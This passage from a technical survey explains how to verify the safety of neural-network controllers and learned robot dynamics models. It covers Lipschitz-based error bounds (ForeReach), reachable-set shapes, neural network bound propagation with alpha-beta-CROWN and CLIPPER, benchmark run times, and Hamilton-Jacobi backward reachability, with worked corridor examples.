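Here e_k is the direction of the separation, G describes how the later steps stretch or shrink it, P selects the coordinates that matter for safety, and C accounts for nonlinearity. In the corridor, G is 1.05² and C is zero, so the half-width is at least 1.10a.

Gaussian-process bands avoid the impossibility result because choosing a kernel already makes an assumption about the error away from the data. Data are still needed even with such an assumption. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) argues that deterministic guarantees need extra assumptions about the dynamics and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. A grid with ten values for each of six state and two action coordinates has 100 million points.

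### How ForeReach works

Huang and colleagues' own check, ForeReach, gives up the third property. Engineers must supply a limit on how quickly the modelling error can change. Write z for a state and action together, and r_k(z) for coordinate k of the error. The limit is a table of numbers L_kℓ such that, for any two points z and z′ in a chosen domain,

|r_k(z) − r_k(z′)| ≤ Σ_ℓ L_kℓ |z_ℓ − z′_ℓ|.

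Using a separate number for each pair of coordinates matters because many of these numbers can be zero. For instance, tyre slip may depend on speed and steering but not on the car's position. With a single number in place of the table, ForeReach could not certify any plan.

ForeReach first tests the limit against the data. Let r̃_i be the measured error at observation z_i and let σ bound the noise. If two observations satisfy

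|r̃_i,k − r̃_j,k| > Σ_ℓ L_kℓ |z_i,ℓ − z_j,ℓ| + 2σ_k,

the supplied bounds contradict the data, and ForeReach stops. Otherwise it uses the observations to bound the error over the set Z of states and actions possible at the current step. Let D_i,k(Z) be the largest value of Σ_ℓ L_kℓ |z_ℓ − z_i,ℓ| for any z in Z. The error in coordinate k then lies between

max over i of [r̃_i,k − σ_k − D_i,k(Z)] and min over i of [r̃_i,k + σ_k + D_i,k(Z)].

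Each observation gives a range for the model's error that widens with distance from that observation, and the true error must lie in all of these ranges. ForeReach applies the model to the current set of states, adds the error range, and repeats this until the horizon. It stores each set as a zonotope (a symmetric shape with flat faces).

The check issues a certificate only if the tube reaches the horizon and avoids the unsafe set. Otherwise, the result is undecided and is reported with one of three causes. If the data contain a contradiction, engineers need new bounds. If the tube leaves the domain where the limit applies, or the computation cannot bound the model's nonlinearity, they need to extend the domain or improve the computation. If the tube comes too close to the unsafe set, they can collect observations along the route or test a plan with more clearance.

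Suppose that noise-free observations densely cover offsets up to 0.8 in the corridor and show no error. The error at an offset x beyond 0.8 is then at most L(x − 0.8). If L = 0.05, the worst trajectory from 0.6 ends at 0.992, and the check passes. If L = 0.1, it ends at 1.007, and the result is undecided. Adding an observation at 0.9 that also shows no error lowers this endpoint to 0.987, and the check passes.

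These figures are for a single worst trajectory. ForeReach bounds the error over a whole set, which gives a wider range. For the set from 0 to 0.6, every observation is at least 0.3 from one end, so the first error range is ±0.3L even though the data cover the set densely. Splitting the initial set into short intervals removes most of this extra width.

### Where the Lipschitz bound comes from

The data can show that L, the assumed Lipschitz constant of the error, is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the error may change sharply between observations. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) likewise states that, without sampling every point, one can construct a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper one.

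Statistical estimates of L need further assumptions. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) repeatedly draw batches of random pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. They estimate L as the distribution's upper end plus a margin. The stated confidence in this estimate holds only in the limit of large batches, and only for the region they sample. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a finite-sample guarantee. With 461 samples and 99% confidence, a new pair from the same distribution exceeds the estimated limit with probability below 1%. However, a controller that exploits the model may spend much of its time among the pairs that exceed the limit.

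Huang and colleagues tested three slope estimators on a system whose error was flat at every sampled speed and rose steeply at higher speeds. All three estimated a slope of zero. They recommend deriving L from the equations of motion with a range for each uncertain parameter, or from a certified bound on a model of the error plus a separate bound on what that model leaves out.

This makes L larger than necessary, but the resulting loss of certified plans can be modest. In a simulated car experiment, ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe plans near the data when each design parameter could vary by 5%. Allowing 20% made L about 2.8 times its tight value and reduced this share to 87.0%.

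A bound that is too small can be much more harmful. In another test, the true Lipschitz constant was about 32 times the supplied bound, yet the data passed the consistency test. The tube was too narrow, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. With measurement noise, the same bound gave an undecided result, but only because the noise widened the tube. Even when the bound was halved again, the test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

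### Results with and without nearby data

The experiments compare plans that pass near the observations (supported plans) with plans that go elsewhere (unsupported plans). In the first simulation, the model of a point mass omitted drag and a sideways force that set in at higher speeds. With 100 observations, a single error bound fitted to all the data certified every unsupported plan. Its tubes contained none of these plans' true trajectories, and half of the plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of the unsupported plans, including the half that were safe, and certified 99.8% of the safe supported plans.

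The second simulation used the dynamic bicycle, a car model with six state coordinates whose tyres lose grip in hard turns. The observations covered hard turns in one direction, and the unsupported plans turned the other way. The comparison included an earlier Lipschitz method by Alanwar and colleagues. The table gives averages over ten repetitions with 400 observations.

| Method | Unsupported plans: true trajectory inside the tube | Supported plans: share of safe plans certified |
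|---|---|---|
| One error bound for all data | 0.045 | 0.980 |
| One error bound per region | 0.902 | 0.070 |
| Gaussian-process band, ±3σ | 0.102 | 1.000 |
| Alanwar and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| ForeReach | 1.000 | 0.983 |

More data made the single error bound worse on unsupported plans. Its tubes contained 42.2% of the true trajectories with 25 observations and 4.5% with 400. The extra observations all came from the covered region, so they narrowed the bound without adding information about the other turns. The same increase in data raised ForeReach's certified recall, the share of safe supported plans it certified, from 0.490 to 0.983.

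ForeReach's perfect score in the middle column is less impressive than it looks because it counts only tubes that reached the horizon, and 94.7% of the unsupported plans left the domain before that. For the rest, the theorem guarantees containment if L is valid, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. Verifying L is the hardest part on hardware, but the researchers could do it here because they had written the equations of the simulated "real" system.

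A further experiment took its plans from a learned policy that produced 20 actions at a time. The policy was a neural network trained to imitate a trajectory optimiser, so the experiment does not test a controller that has exploited its own model. It does show how much the location of the observations matters:

| Observations | Certified recall, observations on a fixed grid | Certified recall, observations along the policy's routes |
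|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.356 | 0.521 |
| 50 | 0.514 | 0.694 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.826 |
| 400 | 0.695 | 0.971 |

Fifty observations along the routes were as useful as 400 on the grid.

### From a fixed sequence to a feedback controller

For a fixed action sequence, ForeReach combines the set of possible states at each step with one known action. A feedback controller's action depends on the state, so the check also has to bound the controller's outputs over the whole set. Pairing every possible state with every possible action is sound, but it includes pairs that never occur, such as a robot near the right wall steering further right. The resulting tube may be too wide to certify anything, so a useful check has to track which action goes with each state.

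The impossibility result also holds for a fixed, deterministic feedback controller. The two imagined systems pass through the same states until they reach the unobserved point, so the controller applies the same actions to both. They still separate by 2a at the next step, and feedback can bring them closer together or push them further apart only after that.

Feedback also affects the size of the modelling error. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, derive a bound in which the error grows with the robot's distance from its planned path and with the strength of the correction. In a simplified version, let e be the distance from the path, λ the rate at which the controller reduces it when the model is exact, and κe the largest correction. If the error is at most c on the path and has Lipschitz constant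 L, then

de/dt ≤ −λe + c + L(1 + κ)e.

If the robot starts on the path and λ > L(1 + κ), its distance from the path stays at or below c/(λ − L(1 + κ)). With λ = 1, L = 0.2 and κ = 2, this bound is 2.5c, compared with c if the error were the same everywhere. Raising κ to 4 makes the denominator zero, so the formula gives no lasting bound. This is because strong corrections take the robot to actions where the model may be much less accurate.

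In Knuth and colleagues' tests with a simulated quadrotor, feedback increased the deviation from plans that ignored where the data were. The largest deviation averaged 4.3 without feedback and 10.6 with it. The controller calculated its corrections from the learned model, which was badly wrong away from the data. For plans that stayed near the data, feedback kept the deviation to about 0.01 or less.

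### Comparing the controller's states with the data

Engineers can look for gaps in the data before they compute any tubes:

1. Run the fixed controller in the learned model for the full horizon, from many states in the initial set, including its edges. Add errors from the error set at each step, some of them at its limits, and record every state with its action.
2. Divide each coordinate by a typical range, so that metres and radians are comparable. For each recorded pair, find the distance to the nearest calibration observation, and keep the largest distance in each run.
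3. Calculate the same distance for each held-out run, using only observations from the other runs. Flag any controller run whose distance is larger than is usual for these.
4. If a justified L is available, use it to calculate the range of possible errors at each recorded pair. Flag every pair whose range is not wholly inside the error set.
5. Collect real transitions near the flagged pairs under conditions where a mistake is harmless, for example at a safe distance from obstacles if position does not affect the dynamics. Then measure the error again and repeat the comparison.

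Huang and colleagues calculated a similar distance for their learned policy. Their check, ForeReach, abstained on 5.1% of the plans in the quarter nearest to the data and on 95.9% of those in the farthest quarter. The distance uses only states, so it would miss an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. It also predicts when ForeReach will abstain, which is not the same as predicting a collision.

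Choosing a threshold from held-out runs is a rule of thumb. Knuth and colleagues derive one from L. They trust the model at all points within a distance r of selected training observations, and bound the error there by

ε = L b + e,

where b is the greatest distance from any trusted point to the nearest of these observations, and e is the largest error at the observations. If L is below 1 and r exceeds e/(1 − L), a predicted pair within r − ε of one of them is at least ε inside the trusted region. In a two-dimensional simulation, ε was 0.215, and the largest deviation from a plan in 70 runs was 0.199. The method assumes deterministic dynamics.

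Step 5 resembles the training advice in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), which is to collect more real data wherever a policy exploits the model and then refit the model. For a check before deployment, engineers have to keep the controller fixed while they fill the gaps. If they retrain it on the new data, it may move to other states, and they have to start the comparison again.

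The learned model can show whether the controller will stay in the region where the model is accurate, without assuming in advance that it will. While the real trajectory is inside that region, the model's errors along it belong to the error set, so it is one of the trajectories that the check allows for. If all of those trajectories remain in the region until the horizon, the real one does too. Simulated runs cover only some of them, so proving that they all remain requires the full set of states that the closed loop can reach.

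## Computing every state the controller could reach

Set propagation computes this set one step at a time by moving a whole set of states through the closed loop. Wherever an exact calculation would be too hard, it uses a larger set that is easier to describe. Together, the sets for all the steps over-approximate the forward reachable tube.

### From one set to the next

Let R(0) be a set that contains the initial set, and let R(t) be the computed set for step t. To get from R(t) to R(t+1), a tool goes through five operations:

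1. Test whether R(t) meets the unsafe set U. If it does, the check cannot return "safe".
2. Bound the controller's actions by finding a set that contains π(x) for every x in R(t).
3. Test whether all these states and actions lie in the region where the error set D is valid.
4. Pass the states and actions through the learned model, to find a set that contains f̂(x, π(x)) for every x in R(t).
5. Add every error in D to every point of that set. The result is R(t+1).

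If every set up to R(T) passes the tests, the controller is safe over the horizon. The third operation ensures that the real modelling errors belong to D, so the real trajectory stays inside the computed sets. If D varies with the state, the tool adds the largest errors possible anywhere in R(t).

The tests apply only at the control steps, but the robot also moves between them. A robot that never exceeds 1 m/s and runs at 50 steps per second travels at most 0.02 m between tests, so it is always within 0.01 m of a tested position. Enlarging each obstacle by 0.01 m on every side accounts for this movement.

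### The corridor with errors of up to 0.02

In the corridor example, the set at each step is an interval. If D runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the highest offset follows u(t+1) = 1.05 u(t) + 0.02, and the lowest follows l(t+1) = 1.05 l(t) − 0.02.

| Step | Lowest offset | Highest offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | −0.020 | 0.650 |
| 4 | −0.086 | 0.816 |
| 6 | −0.136 | 0.940 |
| 7 | −0.163 | 1.007 |
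| 10 | −0.252 | 1.229 |

The tube touches the wall on the seventh step and its highest final offset is 1.229, although the model on its own predicts a highest offset of 0.977. For an error bound ε, the highest final offset is about 0.977 + 12.58ε, which stays below 1 only if ε is less than about 0.0018, one eleventh of the bound used here.

With errors of up to 0.02, the verdict is "undecided". A more careful calculation would give the same result, because the computation has not widened the tube in this case. Each offset in the table's intervals can result from some sequence of allowed errors. It is still unknown whether the real errors ever push the robot towards the wall for long enough to violate the constraint.

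The third operation fails even earlier, because the held-out transitions all start at offsets of 0.8 or less and the tube extends to 0.816 after four steps.

### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

When the state has more than one coordinate, the shape used to represent the sets matters. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each coordinate its own interval. A box takes little memory to store and little computation to test, but it cannot represent dependence between coordinates. Suppose each control step rotates the set of possible positions by 45 degrees. If the set starts as a square of side 1, the box that contains it has side √2 after one step. Rotating that box in turn requires a box of side 2. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

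A zonotope avoids it. It has a centre c and directions g₁, …, g_m, and it contains all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, with every α_i between −1 and 1.

A tool can rotate or stretch a zonotope exactly by applying the same operation to its centre and directions. Adding a box of errors is also exact, but it appends one direction per coordinate at every step. For a machine with six state coordinates, 50 steps add 300 directions. Tools keep the list short by merging directions, but each merge enlarges the set. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a set with one corner cut off.

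*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses star sets. A star set, like a zonotope, is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but its weights α satisfy linear constraints Cα ≤ d instead of each lying between −1 and 1. Cutting a star set along a plane gives another star set. This suits networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. An exact calculation cuts the set where a unit switches between these two cases and follows both parts. The drawback is that the number of parts can double at every unit.

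The first three shapes have flat faces. A Taylor model can also represent curved sets, because it describes each coordinate as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Multiplying polynomials raises their degree, so tools drop the highest-degree terms and widen the interval to cover them. The intervals together form a box, which grows by wrapping.

### Bounding a small network

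The controller is usually the hardest part to bound. Consider a small one whose input x lies between −1 and 1 and whose action is

a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The action is 0 for negative x, equals x for x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x, so its true range is 0 to 0.5.

Interval bounds treat each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. A difference of −0.5 would require x to be negative in the first unit and 1 in the second.

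Linear bounds keep track of x by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the lines

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. For the first unit the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and for the second it is 0.25x + 0.25. An upper bound on the action combines the first unit's upper line with the second unit's lower line:

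a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.75 for every x. A lower bound combines the other two lines:

a ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25).

With α = 0.25 this gives −0.25. A bound holds for any choice of α, but some choices make it tighter. For example, setting α = 0 loosens the upper bound from 0.75 to 1. Tools search for good values automatically.

Splitting the input at zero tightens the bounds further. For x between −1 and 0, both units output zero, so the action is zero. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit's output is exactly x, and new bounding lines for the second unit give 0.5x ≤ a ≤ 0.5.

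| Method | Bounds on the action |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, input split at 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 |

For a deep network, the tool works backward from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the input. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as computing a gradient, and one graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of pieces of the input at once.

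### Keeping the controller and the model together

Suppose the small controller steers a machine whose next state is x − a. The true next states run from −1 to 0.5. A tool that bounds the action between −0.25 and 0.75, and then subtracts that interval from the interval for x, computes a range of −1.75 to 1.25, which is twice as wide. The lower end of this range pairs x = −1 with an action of 0.75, but the controller's action at x = −1 is zero.

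The tool can instead write the next state as one expression, x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), and draw the lines for the whole of it. The bounds are then

0.5x − 0.5 ≤ next state ≤ 0.25x + 0.25,

which gives −1 to 0.5, the exact range. The difference comes only from when the tool turns a function of x into plain numbers.

This loss grows with every step. Suppose the robot's offset in the corridor would grow by a factor of 1.25 per step without steering, the controller subtracts 0.2 times the offset, which leaves the factor of 1.05, and the model is exact. For offsets from 0 to 0.6, the steering lies between −0.12 and 0. Combining the two ranges separately gives next offsets from −0.12 to 0.75, but the true range is 0 to 0.63. Each further step multiplies the width of the computed interval by 1.25 + 0.2 = 1.45, instead of 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05. The computed tube touches the wall on the third step,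 and after ten steps it runs from −11.8 to 12.8, while the true offsets lie between 0 and 0.977.

The separate calculation gets worse as the controller gets better at correcting the robot. A controller that subtracted half of the offset would lower the true factor to 0.75 but raise the computed one to 1.75.

### The emergency-braking controller of 2019

Tran and colleagues ran into this problem with a controller that brakes a car in front of a stationary obstacle. They trained the controller, a neural network, in the driving simulator CARLA with deep deterministic policy gradient, a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm. The network converted the car's speed and distance from the obstacle into a braking force fifteen times per second. For the check, they described the car's motion with a linear model and trained a second network, with 80 neurons, to convert braking force and speed into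 acceleration.

The braking force depends on the speed, so the two inputs of the second network are linked. Boxes and ordinary polyhedra lost this link, so the sets computed with them were too wide to use after two steps. A star set preserves the link by using the same coefficients α for speed and braking force. For cars starting 97 to 97.5 m away at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, the exact star calculation took 831 seconds for 50 steps. A faster version, which enclosed all the stars in one box after each step, took 104 seconds and was almost as tight.

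The time to collision always had to exceed the time the car would need to stop with full brakes. To find the safe starting conditions, Tran and colleagues divided the distances from 10 to 100 m into nine bands. In each band they began with a range of speeds that passed the check, then kept raising the top speed slightly and checking again until the result was no longer "safe". The table lists some of the speeds they found. They also estimated that full braking from speed v takes v²/25 metres, and the last column is calculated from this estimate using the nearest distance in each band.

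| Starting distance (m) | Highest speed that passed (m/s) | Highest speed at which full brakes would suffice (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35.4 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 41.8 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47.4 |

The learned controller may brake more gently than it could, or the computed sets may have been too wide. The search does not show which, because it stops at the first undecided result.

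The proof behind this table covers 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds. In a run that Tran and colleagues plot, the car started at 25.6 m/s and 97.3 m from the obstacle, and stopped after 128 steps, 1.88 m short of a collision. For a start like this one, the proof shows that full braking could still prevent a collision after 50 steps, but not that the learned controller will brake hard enough during the other 78. Tran and colleagues also compared the linear model with CARLA and found a close match, but they added no error set to account for the difference, so the result applies only to the linear model.

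In the same paper's second case, cruise control behind a car that suddenly brakes, the larger network was harder to verify. With five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the controller passed for all ten ranges of starting positions. With ten such layers, five ranges were undecided, and one of them took more than an hour. Random simulations of the undecided ranges found no violation.

### Branch and bound

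The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how a current tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. The user writes the closed loop as one chain of basic operations, which may include a learned model, and gives a box of starting states. The tool first uses gradients to search for a state that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole box. If these are too loose to prove the requirement holds, it uses branch and bound, which cuts the box in two, bounds each half and keeps splitting the pieces that fail until every piece passes, it finds a violation or time runs out. The user can include modelling errors as extra inputs with their own ranges.

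The choice of where to cut matters because the number of boxes can grow quickly. Halving every side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 boxes, and halving every side again produces almost 17 million. A common rule is to cut the coordinate with the largest product of slope and width, since that coordinate contributes most to the spread of the linear bound.

The tutorial computes a tube by applying one-step bounds repeatedly and enclosing each result in a new box. This keeps the controller and the model together within a step, but each new box discards the links between coordinates, so wrapping returns. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead joins all the steps of the horizon into a single chain. Its method, CLIPPER, first computes a box for each step. Where a box fails the test, CLIPPER computes new linear bounds as functions of the starting state and the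 errors at all earlier steps, with no boxes in between.

CLIPPER can also split the set at a later step, whereas most tools split only the initial set. When Akinwande and colleagues allowed both approaches 96 pieces, splitting at later steps made the final set's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems, but took 15% to 25% longer.

### Benchmark sizes and run times

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of an annual competition for closed-loop verification. Four of the requirements were false. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove each of the other eight on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. CORA is an established tool based on zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals. A dash means the tool did not find a proof.

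| Problem | State coordinates | Steps | Time covered (s) | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 10 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 6 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
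| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 6 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 | – | – | – |

Reachability calculations have become much faster since 2019. The cruise-control problem has the same starting ranges as the one Tran and colleagues studied, and a network of the same size. Their ten checks took 51 minutes in total, compared with half a second for CLIPPER. The tasks differ somewhat, since the 2019 calculation also bounded the cars' motion between control steps, while the 2026 one moved the cars forward in 0.1-second jumps.

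CORA was faster on the car and the navigation robot, both of which turn as they drive. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that wrapping explains the difference, because CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes. The two navigation rows differ only in the controller. One controller was trained robustly, on deliberately disturbed inputs, and both tools verified it several times faster than the other.

The number of coordinates does not explain every failure. The docking problem has only four coordinates and linear equations of motion, but its initial set spans 36 units in each position coordinate. The car problem, which CLIPPER and CORA solved, starts from a square with sides of 0.05.

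These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a model-based reinforcement learning controller. Every benchmark describes the machine with hand-written equations, whereas a learned model would add a second network to every step. Akinwande and colleagues list an error set of zero for most of the problems and allow an error of 0.0001 in one coordinate for the car. A realistic error set would widen every tube. In these tests the controller was easier to bound than the equations of motion, which caused most of the looseness. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the car's controller could switch on or off within the computed sets.

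### Planners, cameras and contact

Many model-based methods choose each action with a planner, which the tools above cannot bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports operations such as arithmetic, common network layers and maxima, but not solving an optimisation problem. The tutorial does use the tool to solve a planning problem, but only for a single current state, and a tube needs the planner's answers for a whole set of states. Those answers can change abruptly between almost identical states, for example when the planner can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Engineers can still get a sound tube by allowing any action within the motors' limits, but this ignores how the planner chooses actions and will rarely prove anything. They could also train a network to imitate the planner and verify the network, but the result would hold only if they deployed the network in the planner's place.

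Controllers that act on camera images pose a different problem because nobody can write down the set of images that a set of states might produce. Cai, Fan and Bak studied an image-based braking problem in which a generative network replaces the camera and draws an image for each distance. They divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For one controller, 3,868 cells remained undecided after a reported 374 hours of processor time, and they could combine at most three steps into one calculation. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these cells, leaving 2,752 undecided. For some of the cells they settled, they used a simple braking-distance argument that needs no analysis of the network. A proof that a cell is safe covers only the images that the generative network can draw.

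Contact is the main obstacle for legged robots and robot hands, and none of the nine systems in the competition touches anything. When a foot lands, its velocity changes almost at once, so a set of states soon separates into very different parts if the foot has landed in some of them and not in others. A four-footed robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, and the tool must either follow each combination that can occur or enclose them all in one large set. Learned models don't remove this difficulty, and they tend to smooth out the impact, which makes their errors largest at landing.

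### Long horizons

No problem in the table runs for more than 50 steps, which is one second for a walking robot with 50 control steps per second. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) likewise describes these methods as limited for long horizons and many state coordinates, and attributes this to the nonlinearity that networks introduce. Longer steps would cover more time, but the machine would move further between tests. Continuous-time tools also bound the motion between tests. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines Taylor models of the motion with linear bounds on the networks in one parallel program.

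Using an invariant region avoids the long calculation, because a proof about one step covers all later steps. Engineers choose a function V and a level c, and show that from every state with V(x) < c, the next state also has V(x) < c under every allowed error. The tutorial by Li and colleagues turns this condition into inequalities over a box, which alpha-beta-CROWN can check.

In the corridor, let V be the distance from the centre line. If a stronger controller reduced the growth factor to 0.9, a robot within 0.6 of the centre would be at most 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.56 away after one step, so it would stay within 0.6 and never reach the wall. With the original factor of 1.05, no such region exists, because a robot at any distance from the centre can move further out. The tutorial describes how to train V and the controller together so that the proof succeeds. For a fixed controller, engineers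 can adjust only V. If no V works, they can still ask which starting states are safe for a limited time.

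## Working backwards to find the safe starting states

With errors of up to 0.02, the corridor robot's forward tube touches the wall on the seventh step. The interval for each step contains the offsets that the robot could reach from any start in the initial set, so the tube does not show which starts are dangerous. Engineers could cut the initial set into pieces and compute a forward tube for each, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state coordinates. A backward reachable tube covers all the starts in one computation. It begins with the unsafe set and adds, step by step, the states from which some allowed error can bring the machine into the set built so far.

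### The corridor in reverse

Let c(k) be the lowest offset from which allowed errors can push the robot into the wall within k steps. With no steps left, c(0) = 1. With k steps left, the most harmful error takes the robot from x to 1.05x + 0.02, and the robot is at risk if this new offset is at least c(k − 1). Hence

c(k) = (c(k − 1) − 0.02) / 1.05.

| Steps left | Lowest offset at risk |
|---|---|
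| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.809 |
| 5 | 0.697 |
| 7 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.459 |

The robot begins with ten steps left, so starting states below about 0.459 are safe. They make up 77% of the initial set. The row for seven steps agrees with the forward tube, since a robot that starts at 0.6 is just inside the region from which it can hit the wall within seven steps.

Starts between 0.459 and 0.6 are undecided. If the model were exact, the robot would be safe from any start below 0.614. From 0.5, it would end at 0.814 without errors, and the errors would have to add 0.186 to cause a collision. They can add at most 0.252 in ten steps, so they would have to push towards the wall most of the time.

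If operators can place the robot only to within 0.01, they should aim for starting offsets below 0.449 rather than the calculated limit of 0.459. That limit also relies on applying the error set to offsets above 0.8, where nobody has measured the error, because the worst trajectory from 0.459 passes 0.8 on the seventh step. Engineers can avoid this by treating offsets above 0.8 as forbidden whenever the model still has another step to predict. The safe starts then run from 0 to about 0.373.

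### A value for every state

The Hamilton-Jacobi method extends this calculation to several coordinates. It describes the unsafe set U by a function l(x) that is negative inside U, zero on its boundary and positive outside. In the corridor, l(x) = 1 − x. For a round obstacle, l can be the distance to the centre minus the radius. For several obstacles, it can be the minimum of their individual functions.

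The value of a state is the lowest that l gets before the horizon T, under the worst allowed error:

V(x, t) = min over errors d(·) of [min over times s from t to T of l(x(s))].

The backward tube is the set of states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0, because from each of these states some allowed error brings the machine into U. V also measures how much room is left. In the corridor, V(x, 0) is about 0.748 − 1.629x for starts x ≥ 0. At x = 0.3 this is 0.26, so the robot stays at least 0.26 from the wall whatever allowed errors occur.

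To compute V in continuous time, let f̂(x, π(x)) be the rate at which the learned model moves the state under the controller. Consider a short time δ. The lowest value of l occurs either now or later, so

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over d in D of V(x + δ(f̂(x, π(x)) + d), t + δ) }.

Expanding the second term to first order in δ, and then letting δ shrink to zero, gives a partial differential equation:

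min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H = min over d in D of p · (f̂(x, π(x)) + d).

The gradient of V, written p, describes how V changes with each coordinate. The Hamiltonian, H, is the rate at which the machine's motion changes V under the worst error. The computation starts at the horizon, where V equals l, and works back to time zero. The term l(x) − V keeps V from rising above l, so a machine that enters the unsafe set and leaves it again still counts as violating the constraint.

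A learned model usually predicts the change per control step, but H uses a rate, so engineers have to divide both the prediction and the error bounds by the step length.

*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) gives the equation in its usual form, as a game between two players. One player chooses actions to raise the value, and the other chooses disturbances to lower it, so H contains a maximum over actions as well as a minimum over disturbances. The resulting tube contains the states from which no controller can guarantee safety. When the controller is fixed, its action π(x) replaces the maximum. The tube then also includes states from which a better controller could have stayed safe, such as an offset of 0.5 in the corridor.

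### The sign of the error term

If D is a box in which the error in coordinate i lies between −b_i and b_i, the minimum in H has a simple formula. Each error takes the end of its range that lowers the product p_i d_i, which is −b_i when p_i is positive and b_i when it is negative. Hence

H = p · f̂(x, π(x)) − (|p₁|b₁ + … + |p_n|b_n).

No search over errors is needed. For example, if p = (0.6, −0.8) and the box is ±0.0034 by ±0.0036 per step, the errors lower H by 0.0049 per step.

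Gupta and Hwang print the equation with a plus sign in front of the sum. They derive it for a goal the machine should reach, where the most harmful error keeps the machine away. They note that for an unsafe set the error should minimise the Hamiltonian instead, but they do not write out that version. Their definitions of the forward and backward tubes have a similar problem. They require the condition to hold "for all" errors in D, but a sound check needs every state for which it holds for some error.

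In the corridor, with the plus sign, each step back uses (c(k − 1) + 0.02)/1.05, and the lowest offset in the tube with ten steps left becomes 0.768. The check would then clear the whole initial set, including the starts between 0.459 and 0.6. It would even be more lenient than a check that ignored errors, for which the limit is 0.614.

The plus sign gives the set of states from which the robot hits the wall whatever the errors are, which is useful as a second calculation. If the error set is valid, starts below 0.459 are safe, starts of 0.768 or more are certain to lead to a collision, and starts in between are undecided.

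It is unclear from Gupta and Hwang's results which sign their experiments used, although in one case the computed safe set was smaller than the true one, as expected with the minus sign. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define the tube with "there exists" a disturbance and take the minimum for a fixed controller. Their version is the better starting point for engineers who want to implement the check.

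The dynamics enter the equation only through H, so one can also bound H from recorded trajectories without fitting a model. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind by Choi and colleagues. That method needs a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and its bound becomes more cautious with distance from the data, as ForeReach's does. The 2026 paper's own method doesn't need the Lipschitz constant, but it assumes the dynamics are linear in their unknown parameters.

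### Gupta and Hwang's experiments

Gupta and Hwang applied this method to a learned neural network model and a neural network controller. To their knowledge, nobody had computed a backward tube over a neural network before. They computed a backward tube only when the forward tube met an obstacle.

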